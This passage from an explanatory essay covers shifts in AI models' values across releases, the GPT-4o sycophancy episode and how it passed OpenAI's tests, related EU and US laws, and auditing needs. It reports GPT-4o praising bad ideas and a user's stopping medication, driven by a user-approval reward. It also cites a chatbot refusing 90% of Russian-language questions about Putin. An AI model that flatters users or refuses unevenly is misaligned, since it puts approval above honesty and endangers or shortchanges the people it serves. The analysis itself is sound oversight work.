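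Deciding what to do with the result is harder. Anthropic writes that it doesn't yet know how these differences affect users or how much of the variation between languages is desirable. A developer can refuse to release a model that deletes users' files, but nobody has set a limit on how much more cautious one model may be than the last. For now, Anthropic's staff could treat a profile as a reason to look more closely, but they would have to decide case by case how to respond.

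### How GPT-4o's flattery got past the tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including terrible business ideas and one user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed explanation on 2 May. The update made the model put pleasing the user ahead of honesty when the two conflicted, which is a shift in expressed values even though sycophancy is not a position on an issue.

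OpenAI's explanation is unusually specific about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward could favour flattery without anyone intending it.

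A small invented example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward but 2 points higher on users' ratings, and w is the weight of those ratings. The net reward for flattery is

$$-1 + 2w$$

Training discourages flattery when the weight w is below 0.5 and encourages it when w is above 0.5, so a seemingly minor increase from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses its effect.

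Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. The trial was a poor safeguard because it depended on users' approval, as the new reward did. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

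Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to announce even subtle changes. Some of this is visible in later releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported less sycophancy than in GPT-4o. OpenAI also published safety results when it updated the existing GPT-5.6 model in August 2026.

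The remedy still addressed only sycophancy. A test for it would catch a repeat of the GPT-4o episode, but not a model that became stricter about divorce or less willing to criticise the police. The episode was also easy to notice because the flattery was absurd and appeared in many kinds of conversation. A change of the same size confined to one political topic could last much longer before anyone complained.

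### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. The documentation must describe the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and the results of its evaluations. Open-source models are exempt from much of this unless they pose a systemic risk. The documentation could help explain a value shift, but developers give it to regulators on request, and the public gets only a summary of the training content.

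The Act doesn't require developers to measure political or moral positions, so a company that never runs a values survey breaks no rule. If it does run one, the results arguably belong in its file as part of the evaluations. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice has them consider tendencies such as discriminatory bias and disregard for fundamental rights. A severe shift might count as one of these, but an ordinary move from warmth towards caution wouldn't.

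California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is better suited to comparing releases in one respect, because it requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include fairly basic information, such as the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events like more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An update like GPT-4o's might not count as a substantial modification, and even if it did, the developer would not have to report how the model's opinions had changed.

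Only the US federal purchasing rules deal directly with political values. Under the neutrality standard in the July 2025 executive order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show compliance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and officials must avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Three months after the order, Axios reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

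The White House's budget office gave agencies more detailed instructions in December 2025. Agencies must obtain documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles.

Because the order focuses on intention, an accidental lean from imbalanced training data wouldn't obviously break the rule. The order also sets a standard for each model a government agency buys but doesn't address how far that model's values have moved from its predecessor's, so two successive models could both count as neutral and still give different advice.

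None of these laws requires a developer to measure or announce a value shift. Timoneda similarly argues that developers can currently change their systems' political speech without notice and face no external check on its content.

### What auditors need

Without such duties, the public depends largely on independent researchers, who need to know which system they are testing. *Changing Tunes*, the 36-week study of political answers, ends by calling for continuous auditing and more transparency about updates. The most basic requirement is fixed snapshots, meaning model names that always refer to the same weights and settings. A researcher can then repeat a test months later and attribute any change to noise or to the surrounding software.

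That software also needs documentation. Timoneda points out that a political answer can depend on written guidelines, the judgment of the people who rate answers, the system prompt, a classifier that blocks requests, and a filter that alters replies. Developers disclose only some of these, so an outsider usually can't tell which produced a given answer. In a study by Urman and Makhortykh that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A survey alone can't show whether the model learned that difference or a filter imposed it.

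*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who couldn't readily tell which model they were getting under the Fable name. Fable 5's safeguards screen for distillation attempts and for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development. Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to an Opus model instead and notify the user. Flagged requests from programmers are blocked by default, though programmers can choose to have another model answer.

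Questions about God or abortion should rarely set off these safeguards. But an auditor who sends thousands of nearly identical prompts might conceivably look like someone trying to copy the model, so it would be wise to record which model gave each answer.

If developers announced updates and retirements in advance, researchers could test the old and new versions side by side before the old one disappears. Grok 3 is no longer available, so a researcher who suspects that its answers on immigration also differed from Grok 4.3's cannot check.

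Access to a model can also end with little warning for reasons outside the developer's control. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

Developers could let outsiders test old models without keeping every one in service. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This promise makes later tests possible but doesn't give outsiders a right to run them. A company could load an old model for a few days each year and let approved researchers submit questions in bulk.

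A cheaper option is for each developer to ask every release the same large set of questions and publish all the answers. Anyone could then compare the releases years later, but only on those questions. Models with open weights, such as DeepSeek's, avoid this limit because anyone with a copy of an old version can ask it new questions.

### Why developers don't disclose more

Companies most often defend secrecy by citing competition and safety. OpenAI cited both in 2023 when it withheld details of GPT-4's data and training. A precise account of the preference data would help rivals, and a full description of the safeguards would help people who want to defeat them. But these concerns mainly justify withholding the causes of a shift in values. A company can still publish how a new release answers 500 political questions without revealing anything about how it was trained, and rivals can already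 get those answers by asking the model.

OpenAI also argued, in an August 2024 release note for GPT-4o, that the differences are hard to measure. It said it would like to tell users exactly how the model's answers had changed, but that finding ways to benchmark and communicate such changes was still a research problem. This was partly true at the time, but it is less convincing now that Anthropic has compared three models on four axes and OpenAI has its own test of political bias. Timoneda designed the conversations in the Grok study so that any developer could run them on its own systems.

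Some changes seem too small to announce. OpenAI gave this reason for saying so little about the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle. But a developer can't know that a change is subtle without a suitable test. A company could run the same tests on every update and report only changes larger than the differences between two runs of one model, so that readers wouldn't have to sort through every minor fluctuation.

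Avoiding bad publicity may be a stronger motive than any of these, though companies have little reason to say so. A card that showed a shift to the right on immigration would anger some customers, while a shift to the left would anger others and might endanger federal contracts. A company can avoid that risk by not measuring the shift. Careful developers therefore have a reason to measure less than careless ones, unless all developers have to publish results from the same test.
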